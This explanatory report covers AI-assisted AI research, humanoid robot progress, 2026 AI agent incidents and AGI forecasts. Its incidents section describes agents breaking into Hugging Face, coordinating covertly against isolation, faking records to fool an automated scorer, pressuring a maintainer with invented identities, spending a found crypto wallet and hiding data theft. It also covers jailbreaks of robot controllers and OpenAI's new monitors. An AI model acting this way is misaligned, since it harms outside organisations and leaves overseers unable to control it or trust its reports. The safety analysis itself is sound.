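AI has made less progress on problems that people have already worked hard on. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial based on a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that each further 1% of speed cost people about $2,500 in working time. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to beat the March 2026 record. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained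 about 1% and 1.5%. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human work would have gained about 4%. The estimate for people is very uncertain, and both models are older than GPT-6 Astra.

### A doubling at one company

The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI but warned that this share was uncertain, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026). Most of the help came from AI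 assisting people. METR did not think AI could yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself.

The scores come from well-specified tasks, and progress on messier work may have been slower. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Naam also thinks Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors.

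Anthropic staff using its best internal model reported a far larger effect, estimating that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. People are poor judges of their own speed, but the two numbers could both be roughly right, because a researcher who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for a training run to finish.

Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but governments that want to plan for an intelligence explosion need to see the evidence.

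OpenAI's figures show no such doubling. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) compares them with those of Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into one index. OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for the leading models since late 2024. The pace of research seems to have roughly doubled at one company, but it is unclear whether the same is happening elsewhere.

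Anyone relying on public models would also notice an acceleration late. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate for Anthropic was about 1.7 before METR included the newest internal models. Companies use such models in their own research for months before anyone else can test them, so a safety plan that starts when a public model crosses a threshold may start too late.

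### Robot sales and prices

Market research firms disagree about how many humanoid robots manufacturers ship. For the first half of 2026, Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, according to Hindustan Times (2026). IDC counted about 25,000, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to Webtekno's *İnsansı Robot Sevkiyatında %432'lik Rekor Artış (Yakında İşletmelerde Görmeye Başlayacağız)* (2026). In the newest figures, Counterpoint Research counted more than 38,000 from January to September, including over 16,000 in the last three months, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). That implies roughly 22,000 in the first half, between the other two counts.

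The firms disagree more about what the robots are used for. Smart Analytics Global says industrial and commercial uses make up over 70% of the market. Counterpoint says more than 60% of shipments in the same half-year were for entertainment, data collection or research, according to an Economist article republished by Hindustan Times. The categories may overlap, since a robot that greets visitors at a theme park is both entertainment and a commercial purchase.

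Counterpoint's newer report makes it doubtful that many humanoids do factory work, because most of the growth came from robots that serve or guide customers. Agibot, the largest manufacturer, expects to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026. Robots from another Chinese company, Galbot, have moved from trials to daily work in pharmacies, but projects in factories and warehouses are mostly still trials. Webtekno reports that Chinese customers bought 78% of the robots in IDC's count, partly for government "robot schools" that train the machines. Many buyers therefore want robots to improve robots, not to replace workers. Shipments are a poor substitute for the measure Lee wanted to watch, which is the share of the workforce that humanoids take over.

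The average price of a humanoid robot from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, from 593,400 yuan to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000), though some of that drop could come from customers choosing smaller models. Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics laboratory at New York University, offers a fairer comparison. He paid around $1 million for a humanoid in the mid-2000s, and an equivalent machine now costs about $50,000.

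IDC's figures give an average of $29,600 per robot across the whole market, almost exactly the price in Binder's model. However, robots do not yet have the ability that Binder assumed.

### Why a sprint record says little about useful work

At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in the summer of 2026, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds. Usain Bolt's human record is 9.58 seconds, and the previous year's fastest robot took more than 20. Understanding AI (2026), Lee's newsletter, explains why roboticists were less impressed than the public.

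A runner repeats one movement on a flat track, where, as the robot maker Brian Machado put it, "the floor doesn't do anything." But most manual work involves objects that move or change shape when touched. A pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water each need a different grip, and a robot has to predict how each will respond.

Running is also easier to practise in a computer simulation. A program can repeat a stride millions of times at little cost, and a simulated track is close enough to a real one for the skill to carry over. Jim Fan, the director of robotics at the chip company Nvidia, calls the drawback of this training the "blind gymnast" problem. The robot performs a rehearsed routine without adapting to its surroundings, so an unexpected kerb or child can make it fall.

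The record shows that robots now have powerful motors and good balance, both of which they will need to carry parcels up stairs. But a robot could halve its sprint time again without getting any better at opening a jar.

### A test with socks and oranges

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published the Humanoid Olympics, a list of 15 manipulation tasks that he thought would challenge the best robots. An eight-year-old could do most of the tasks. Three involved opening doors, and others included making a peanut butter sandwich from a closed jar, turning a sock inside out and peeling an orange.

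The start-up Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten of the tasks within three and a half months, which surprised Holson. Its researchers repeatedly steered a robot through each task by remote control and used the recordings to train its AI model. The sock task alone required 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data. The robot then succeeded 52% of the time on its own, and almost every task took it four to ten times as long as a person.

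The company ran this trial itself, on tasks it had specially trained the robot to do. A robot in an unfamiliar home might do worse. In January 2026 Holson published a list of harder tasks, which included making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, Understanding AI could not find anyone who had announced a solution to any of them.

The newsletter also describes a Galbot robot doing paid work in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse in May 2026, taking boxes off a shelf and dropping them down a chute. It needed about 40 seconds per item, or 90 items an hour, though Galbot said newer installations were twice as fast. Galbot had to train the robot to pick up each new product the warehouse stocked. That might be profitable in a warehouse with a stable range of products, but it would be impractical in a family kitchen.

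### Longer jobs and longer service

The best robot demonstrations involve tasks that take a person a few minutes. Even the two "long" tasks on Holson's second list, taking out the rubbish and frying an egg, take no more than five minutes. Much paid work, such as painting a room or rebuilding an engine, takes hours, and a robot doing it has to keep track of what it has already done. Physical Intelligence's latest model can retain up to 15 minutes of what it has seen by converting it into compressed text.

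Small errors also add up over a long job. A robot that completes each step correctly 95% of the time would finish a 20-step job without a mistake only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it would do so 82% of the time. A software agent can often undo a mistake and try again, but a robot that drops an egg has to clean it up and get another before it can retry.

The machine then has to keep working for years. The Economist points out that doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day in a dusty factory or a greasy kitchen. Reflex, a robot maker in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its machines to survive at least 20 million bends. A wire that bent every five seconds, day and night, would reach that number in a little over three years. Buyers also need to know how often the robot will break down and what each repair will cost, which they can't learn from a demonstration video.

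Some robots that seem to work alone depend on people out of sight. In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a company event, and Understanding AI concludes that hidden operators were almost certainly controlling them. Some firms already pay workers in low-wage countries to supervise small fleets of delivery robots. This can make business sense, and the recordings help train the next model. But these robots depend on human labour, so counting them overstates progress towards self-sufficient AI.

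### Why robots have no time horizon

Robotics has no accepted measure comparable to METR's, partly because the length of a physical task is a poor guide to its difficulty. Catching an egg takes about a second but may be beyond today's robots, while walking across a flat field for an hour is fairly easy. Longer programming tasks do tend to be harder, because they contain more decisions and more chances to make a mistake.

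Tests on robots are also slow. METR's older test had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, with six attempts at each. A robot working at human speed would need about 1,490 hours for a similar set of tasks, or 62 days of continuous work. At a quarter of human speed, it would take about eight months, and someone would have to tidy up after every attempt. METR can run its whole test in about a day if nothing breaks, because many copies of a model can work at once.

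Software tests are easy to reproduce exactly, but robot tests are not, because two laboratories cannot easily set up the same kitchen. A robot might also fail because of its AI, its fingers, a slippery plate or poor lighting, and a single score would not show which. A rough comparison is still possible.

| | AI on METR's computer tasks | Robots on household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task with about 50% success | About a working week | A few minutes at most |
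| Speed compared with a person | Usually several times faster | Four to ten times slower |
| Practice on the test task | None from METR | Hours of remote-controlled examples |

The robot column is based mainly on Physical Intelligence's ten tasks, so it is not a time horizon for robots in general. It still shows how different the two kinds of progress are. A model that does a week's worth of programming in much less than a week can speed up other research. A robot that needs several minutes to handle a sock is useful mostly for the training data it produces.

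### Language models that control robots

General AI might close some of this gap without years of special training. According to The Economist, OpenAI did not design GPT-6 Astra to act in the physical world. But when users connect it to a robotic arm and give it video from the robot's point of view, it can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. Astra apparently did this without the retraining on recorded movements that Häon and Stocking described.

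The article gives no success rate and does not say how long the painting took. Painting also leaves room for error, because the arm stays in one place, the paper doesn't move, and a crooked line does little harm. The example therefore supports Cotra's expectation that general AI will learn unfamiliar physical tasks by trial and error, but only for tasks that allow errors.

Some roboticists already expect to rely on general AI for longer tasks. Theophile Gervet, president of the start-up Genesis AI, thinks robot companies should focus on tasks of five to ten minutes and leave long-term planning to the companies that make general models. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, expects that once a robot can reliably perform a series of dexterous actions, existing AI will be able to link them into complicated jobs.

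Understanding AI doubts that planning and handling can be separated so neatly. People often change their plan because of something they discover with their hands. For example, a plumber who feels a joint starting to crack will stop tightening it and shut off the water. A planner that received only the message "step failed" would have much less information. If this is right, better language models will help robots with orderly jobs such as stocking shelves long before they help with repairs.

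### Brains or bodies

Remote control can show whether a robot is limited by its AI or its body. If a person can steer the robot through a job it cannot do alone, the body is good enough and the AI is the limit. If even a skilled operator fails, better AI will not help much.

By this test, AI was the main obstacle in Physical Intelligence's trial. People had successfully steered the robot through every task many times, but it succeeded only 52% of the time by itself. The Optimus robots are another example, since their bodies could serve drinks when people were apparently controlling them. These cases support Cotra's side of her exchange with Lee.

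But the data also give some support to Lee's emphasis on bodies. The 176 examples of turning a sock inside out took about eight hours, or nearly three minutes each. A person can do it with bare hands in seconds, so the robot was very slow even with a human controlling it. The cause could be its fingers, the controls or the operator's lack of touch feedback.

Touch is probably a large part of it. The Economist reports that the best robot hands match or surpass human hands in dexterity, but Righetti says they are less sensitive. People can easily find a single grain of sand by touch. Matching this would take better sensors as well as software that could interpret their signals. Brooks's doubt about today's touch sensors therefore still stands, although it matters less for jobs a robot can do by sight.

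The evidence suggests that whether AI or hardware limits a robot depends on the job. For slow work that involves familiar objects and tolerates mistakes, existing robot bodies seem adequate, and the AI needs to improve. Fast or delicate work also needs better hands. Durability is a separate problem. Even a very good controller could only reduce wear by moving the robot gently, and could not make a weak motor last ten years.

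A larger version of the remote-control test would be worth funding. Researchers could choose a hundred ordinary jobs and have people do each one by hand, then by remotely controlling a robot, and then have AI control the same robot. Comparing the first two results would show roughly how much performance is lost because of the robot's body and controls. Comparing the last two would show how far the AI still fell short of a human operator, and repeating the test every year would show whether new general models such as Astra were closing that gap.

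Such a test would describe today's robots, not those that a more capable AI might design. It also could not show how AI's rapid progress on checkable tasks will affect work that needs judgment. METR's tests have a similar limit at the top of the scale, because they measure AI against the time a person needs for a task, and there is no such time for a task no human can do. A time horizon can therefore show AI approaching human ability but not how far AI has surpassed it.

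Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in nine months, and most of these robots are not yet doing much. AI may be the main obstacle to making them useful. If so, a software update could change what they can do long after a safety inspector has approved them. Rules for robots should therefore require a new test after each major update, not only before the first sale.

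## Incidents and tests: harm from software agents and from robots

METR's tests measure what AI can do when given a task, and incidents also show what it does that nobody asked for. In 2026, AI agents from at least four companies broke into computer systems without permission. Humanoid robots fell over, ran into a wall and kicked out at people nearby, apparently without seriously hurting anyone. Ordinary factory robots, most of which use no modern AI, have been killing workers for decades.

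### The attack on Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had given them ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use security flaws, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. Each agent's instructions were to break into a target program using only one specified flaw. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.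 The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its tasks have no solution that follows the rules. In OpenAI's own trials, 198 of the 898 tasks remain unsolved by any model. Agents stuck on these tasks kept looking for other ways to pass. The unsolved tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

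OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, so they should not have been discussing anything. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to leave messages for each other. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. About 700 took part in the attack. (Hjalmar Wijk and Cotra work for METR, while Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.)

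Accounts of the motive differ. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's data for answers to the test, and OpenAI's report also describes them as looking for solutions. Wijk and his colleagues concluded that finding answers was not the agents' main motive. Many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. They had worked out how to produce the code that counted as proof of success, but wrongly expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject a code obtained by cheating. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

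The agents did more than look for answers, so keeping test answers off the internet would not have been enough to prevent cheating. An agent that tries to fool its scorer could do so on any work that a machine checks, including the safety research that AI companies plan to hand over to AI.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the break-in, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune. But the agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their instructions, and joined in because the results would help the other agents. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that the group could learn something. At least a fifth showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of what they had done, and about 7% of the records contained small faked entries. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were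 always trying to fool the automated scorer, not people.

The count of agents is more reliable than the explanation of their motives. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages and, allowing for gaps in the records, estimated that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. To work out the motives, they had to interpret a huge volume of reasoning in six days at OpenAI's offices, and they could not run the main research model themselves. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the material. They warn that the model may have made the agents seem better organised or better intentioned than they were, and they cannot rule out that it lied.

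### Missed warnings and what OpenAI changed

Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Agents had begun leaving each other notes during training in May, and an internal team noticed some of this. On June 27 a monitoring alarm led staff to agents in an earlier ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity knocked out the internal service they were using to communicate. OpenAI closed some of the gaps and restarted its cyber tests on July 7. It did not detect the suspicious activity behind the Hugging Face attack until July 19, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

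Training had probably encouraged the behaviour. AI companies train agents by rewarding successful results, and OpenAI's scorers sometimes rewarded agents that had succeeded by going outside their limits. Such attempts became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio suggested a similar explanation in a September essay quoted in Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. A scorer that misses cheating still rewards it, which makes cheating more likely the next time.

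OpenAI has since restricted network access across its research systems and moved high-risk agents to more strongly isolated environments. It is also changing its training to discourage agents from exploiting weaknesses in scorers and tools. Automatic monitors now check the reasoning of far more agents, and OpenAI wants them to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. Under its new rules, staff must pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false.

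OpenAI claims that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also reports that the instructions and software from its commercial coding product cut the tendency to attack off-limits systems to less than 1% of its earlier level in preliminary experiments. Both claims come from the company's own tests after the event. An alarm also went off in June, but the people who answered it let the test continue, so the rule about pausing may matter more than the better alarm.

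### Other cases in 2026

Other companies then found similar cases. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) records that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had hacked into other organisations. Meta disclosed one such case in August, and Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. All of these incidents happened during cybersecurity tests, and one contractor, a start-up called Irregular, ran the tests for both Meta and Google.

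Industry critics blame many of the incidents on the companies' poor security. That explanation fits the Meta case, where a mistake in the test's settings gave the model internet access. A model told to break into a fictional network may simply be doing the exercise on the wrong computers.

It does not explain why an agent would continue after learning about the mistake. In the summer, the UK AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, the model invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. Anthropic told the model that it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real people, but found it "very difficult to shift" from its attack. Anthropic believes its newer models are less likely to do this.

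Some agents reached government websites. In June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian portal for Medicare statistics, which held no personal records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in September and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. Transluce, an AI evaluation lab, found failed attempts to hack a US Education Department site and Canada's national archive. It attributed the first to agents that appeared to come from OpenAI, but was not confident about who was responsible for the second. Other cases were odd rather than dangerous. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, asked to make up and carry out tasks on random web pages, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site, which marked it as spam.

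By mid-October, according to Financiarul, OpenAI's public list had grown to 19 incidents, most of them from May or June. In one, an agent found the details of a cryptocurrency wallet and used the money to buy something it needed for its task, reasoning that the owner had probably abandoned it. Another agent altered an organisation's internal system, kept its access after someone had reversed the changes, and downloaded 147,451 rows of private data. It did not tell the testers what it had done. In the most recent case, from October 6, a model that was supposed to check other models' work tried to upload fraudulent reports about evaluation results.

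Nobody knows how many incidents there have been. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands, though a security incident can be anything from a blocked request to a serious break-in. A California lawsuit alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). METR keeps a list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, but relies mostly on what companies publish and warns that far more severe cases may have gone unreported or unnoticed. In Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI admits that neither it nor the wider AI community has a clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

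None of these incidents is known to have physically injured anyone. The known harm is stolen data, compromised systems and the work of repairing them.

### Deaths and injuries from robots

Robots have a much longer record of physical harm. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 robot-related deaths over 26 years in the US government's census of fatal work injuries. In 78% of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker. Most of the robots were fixed in place, and many of the workers were doing maintenance on them.

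Most of these robots repeated programmed movements, and cutting the power before a repair would prevent many such deaths. Humanoids are harder to make safe this way because they are meant to walk among people, without a fence. Kiến Thức's *Robot Nga gây tranh cãi khi lao về phía khách hàng* explains that a two-legged robot that cuts its motors when it touches someone may fall on them. If it keeps its motors running to regain its balance, it may keep hitting the person.

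*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, such as avoiding collisions, while fewer covered cybersecurity or safety standards. Standards lagged behind the technology.

No public report from 2025 or 2026 appears to document a serious injury caused by an AI-driven humanoid. But self-driving cars are also robots that use AI, and in 2018 one that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona.

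### The lawsuit against Figure

The most serious warning about humanoid robots comes from a lawsuit rather than an injury. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California on November 21, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns. He says he told executives that the company's robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* also reports his claim that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash into a steel refrigerator door.

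Gruendel also alleges that Figure "gutted" a safety plan in the same month that it closed a large funding round, after he had presented the plan to two prospective investors. *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) reports that the company had reached a valuation of $39 billion two months before he sued. Figure calls the allegations falsehoods and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance.

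Even if every allegation were true, the suit would establish only that the robots were strong enough to kill, as cars are, and not how likely they were to do so. The claim about the safety plan is more revealing, because outsiders depend on a company's own safety staff to learn about malfunctions in its workshops.

### Failures in public

Most of what the public knows about humanoid failures comes from short videos. Russia's first AI humanoid fell over at its debut. Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen*, describes a Chinese robot that hit a wall while training for a competition in August 2026, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks. Two months earlier, a humanoid performing martial arts at a show in China accidentally kicked a child. Kowal (2026), in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*, reports that the incident ended well.

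Videos can leave basic facts unclear. In September a humanoid in China kicked an object out of its engineer's hand. Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China* reports that this happened at a public demonstration and that the object was the remote control. HuffPost Greece's *Κίνα* places the event in a laboratory in Shaoxing and identifies the object as the engineer's mobile phone. Nobody was reported hurt, and neither the developers nor the authorities had announced a cause.

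A robot in an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, also became famous for supposedly attacking a customer. After he pushed it, it moved towards him and swung its legs until staff stopped it. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* points out that programming, contact sensors or a remote operator could explain the movements. Kiến Thức suggests that the robot may just have been correcting its balance. There is no good evidence that it chose to retaliate.

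Better balance, force limits and emergency stops would help with most of these failures, but would not have helped with the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which competently pursued a goal their makers did not want. A robot controlled by a language model could fail in either way.

### Whether AI-driven robots refuse harmful commands

Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models that might control robots can recognise a harmful command. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, they asked several models to make decisions for a robot and judged the written answers, without using a physical robot.

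One part of the study varied the description of the person the robot was dealing with, for example by ethnicity or disability, to check whether the models' answers changed. Models labelled people described as "mute" untrustworthy, but not people described as "able-bodied". Another part tested whether models judged harmful tasks acceptable and feasible. Every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. Models accepted taking away a person's wheelchair or cane, and some accepted waving a kitchen knife to intimidate office workers.

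The models in this study are older than those of 2026, which may refuse more of these commands. Approving a command in writing is also easier than carrying it out. A robot that struggles with a jar, for example, might not manage to take someone's cane. But robot makers are working hard to remove this clumsiness, so it is a poor safeguard.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark covers more everyday dangers. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers used AI to generate situations that a robot should avoid, starting from hospital injury reports and images of real places. Models judge which actions are undesirable, and the researchers compare their judgments with people's. The researchers also gave models a written set of rules, called a constitution, and had AI amend the rules to handle difficult cases.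 With the best constitution, the models' judgments matched people's 84.3% of the time.

That leaves a mismatch in nearly one case in six. Some mismatches may be excessive caution, such as refusing to carry scissors, which would make a robot annoying but fairly safe. An average also gives a mistake about a wet floor the same weight as a mistake about bleach, so a robot maker would need to know which cases the model got wrong.

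In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues tried to talk three language-model robot controllers into harmful actions. One controlled a four-legged Unitree robot that was already on sale. Their attempts often had a 100% success rate. The fault clearly came from the language models, since people had long been able to talk chatbots out of their refusals in similar ways.

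A language model's good behaviour may not carry over so easily when developers retrain it on recorded movements, the method Häon and Stocking described. A model that refuses to describe how to hurt someone might still direct a robot to do it. Robot makers therefore need to retest refusals on the robot itself after this retraining.

### Why the counts cannot rank the dangers

Software agents had more widely reported incidents in 2026 than humanoids, while robots have the longer record of deaths. Neither comparison shows which will be more dangerous, because the number of incidents depends heavily on how many agents or robots are in use and what they are doing. Anthropic's three incidents in 141,000 runs are a rate of about one in 47,000. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July for a single set of tests, so even rare failures were likely to appear quickly.

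Humanoids have had far less opportunity to hurt anyone. If each had a 1 in 40,000 chance of seriously injuring someone in a year, a figure invented for illustration, the roughly 38,000 that manufacturers shipped in the first nine months of 2026 would have about a 39% chance of going a full year without a serious injury. Ten million equally dangerous robots would seriously injure about 250 people a year. The clean record so far is therefore compatible with a serious problem later, especially since many of today's robots spend their time giving performances or collecting data.

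Incidents with software agents and robots also come to light differently. Agents leave records that a company can search months later, and many of the 2026 cases were found this way, so part of the apparent surge comes from more searching. A workplace death in the United States should appear in official statistics, but if a robot falls over in a private warehouse, outsiders will probably hear of it only if somebody films it.

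Past incidents are an even poorer guide to superintelligence. An AI takeover would happen only once, so researchers cannot calculate a rate from earlier cases. They can still use the incidents to test particular claims about how AI behaves. Karnofsky assumed in his takeover scenario that many AI systems would work together, while Smith hoped that people could use one company's AI to repair the damage done by another's. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents cooperated although their makers had tried to isolate them. That supports Karnofsky's assumption for copies of the same model. It is little evidence for or against Smith's hope, because every agent came from one company, which had trained its models to collaborate in some settings.

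The agents in this attack were trying to pass a test, which also shows that agents can do harm without wanting power. Dangerous persistence, unauthorised cooperation and attempts to deceive a scorer have all occurred without robots, so research on them does not have to wait for more capable robots.

The same persistence could be more dangerous in a robot. A care robot that has to fetch medicine from a locked cabinet and cannot find the key might report the problem, or it might break the door or take the key from a nurse's pocket. Researchers could test this by giving robots impossible jobs in a laboratory, with a forbidden shortcut within reach, and counting how often they took it. If robots controlled by general AI models took the shortcut more often than robots with simpler controllers, that would suggest the fault came from the models.

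## What forecasters expect, and how definitions move the dates

Forecasters expect AGI anywhere from 2027 to beyond 2050, partly because they define it differently. Some require AI only to write software or pass exams, while others require it to run mines and factories. Most forecasters give a median, the date by which they think there is a 50% chance that the milestone will have been reached.

### An exam and a model Ferrari

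Users of the forecasting website Metaculus predict dates for two kinds of AGI, only one of which requires physical tasks. The easier milestone is "weakly general AI". An older version of the Metaculus question about it, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system to pass four tests. The system must pass for human in conversation, work out what ambiguous words refer to, outscore about three quarters of students on a school mathematics exam, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

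The harder milestone, the "first general AI system", includes a robotics test. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the play-money betting site Manifold, gives the rules. The AI must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car when given suitable robotic equipment and written instructions. It must also pass for human during two hours of questioning by judges trying to expose it, and do well on tests of knowledge and programming.

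In late October 2026, the medians on Metaculus were 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for the general system. The model car may explain much of the three-year gap, but the tougher conversation test probably explains some of it. These dates also change quickly. In June, Metaculus users expected weakly general AI in June 2028. In July, they expected it in August 2028 and the general system in October 2032. Between July and late October, the forecast for weakly general AI moved about one year earlier, and the forecast for the general system moved about two years earlier. The release of GPT-6 Astra in September may have contributed to this shift.

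Assembling one model car is far easier than matching humans at physical work in general. A single demonstration would resolve the question, even if the robot were expensive and soon broke down. The question could also resolve without a car being built, if the developers confidently and credibly stated that their system could build one. So November 2030 is not a forecast of when robots will be able to do plumbing or farm work.

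Metaculus users also expect superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the forecast date for AI that can build the model car. The sum is rough, because just 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for the general system, and their answers ranged from under nine months to almost ten years. But it suggests that many forecasters do not expect good robots to come before superintelligence.

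Forecasters also seem to doubt that robots will quickly transform the economy. Their median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI is 7.4% a year, which would double output in about ten years. Binder's model, with every obstacle included, gave a doubling time of two to three years. Only 35 people made the growth forecast, so it is weak evidence against him, but it shows that someone can expect AGI soon without expecting an industrial explosion soon after.

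### Dates for AI that only has to think

The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland made a similar change. The project moved its dates slightly earlier again in a later update.

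The later update includes a simple calculation based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the forecasters track the excess over 1. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that the excess doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

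This estimate depends heavily on its inputs. After a correction, surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest that the excess doubles every 3.5 months, which would shorten the wait to 15 months. But if uplift today were only 1.04, the low end of a METR study, the excess would have to double almost nine times, which would take nearly four years at five months per doubling.

The group also made forecasts based on METR's time horizons and on AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo finds this somewhat reassuring, but the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. Their forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, so a new law or a long safety pause would make the real dates later.

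Forecasts for automating all AI research tend to be later than forecasts for automating coding, because a company with an automated coder could still need people to decide which experiments to run. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a simplified version of the AI Futures model with deliberately cautious assumptions. The simplified model's median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032, if computing power and methods keep improving at current rates.

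Greenblatt, who helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a bit below 30% in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). He had seen AI do programming work that would take a person months or years, when it could easily test its own results and the work needed no new ideas. It could try a fix, run the tests and repeat until the program worked, so an early mistake did not ruin the project. He still found its judgment poor in many domains. On AI safety research projects, it made bad choices or considered something good when it was not, and he often had to compensate by making it do far more work than a person would need to.

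The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a much later date for AI that needs no physical abilities. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports forecasts for an AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median was 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, was 2047.

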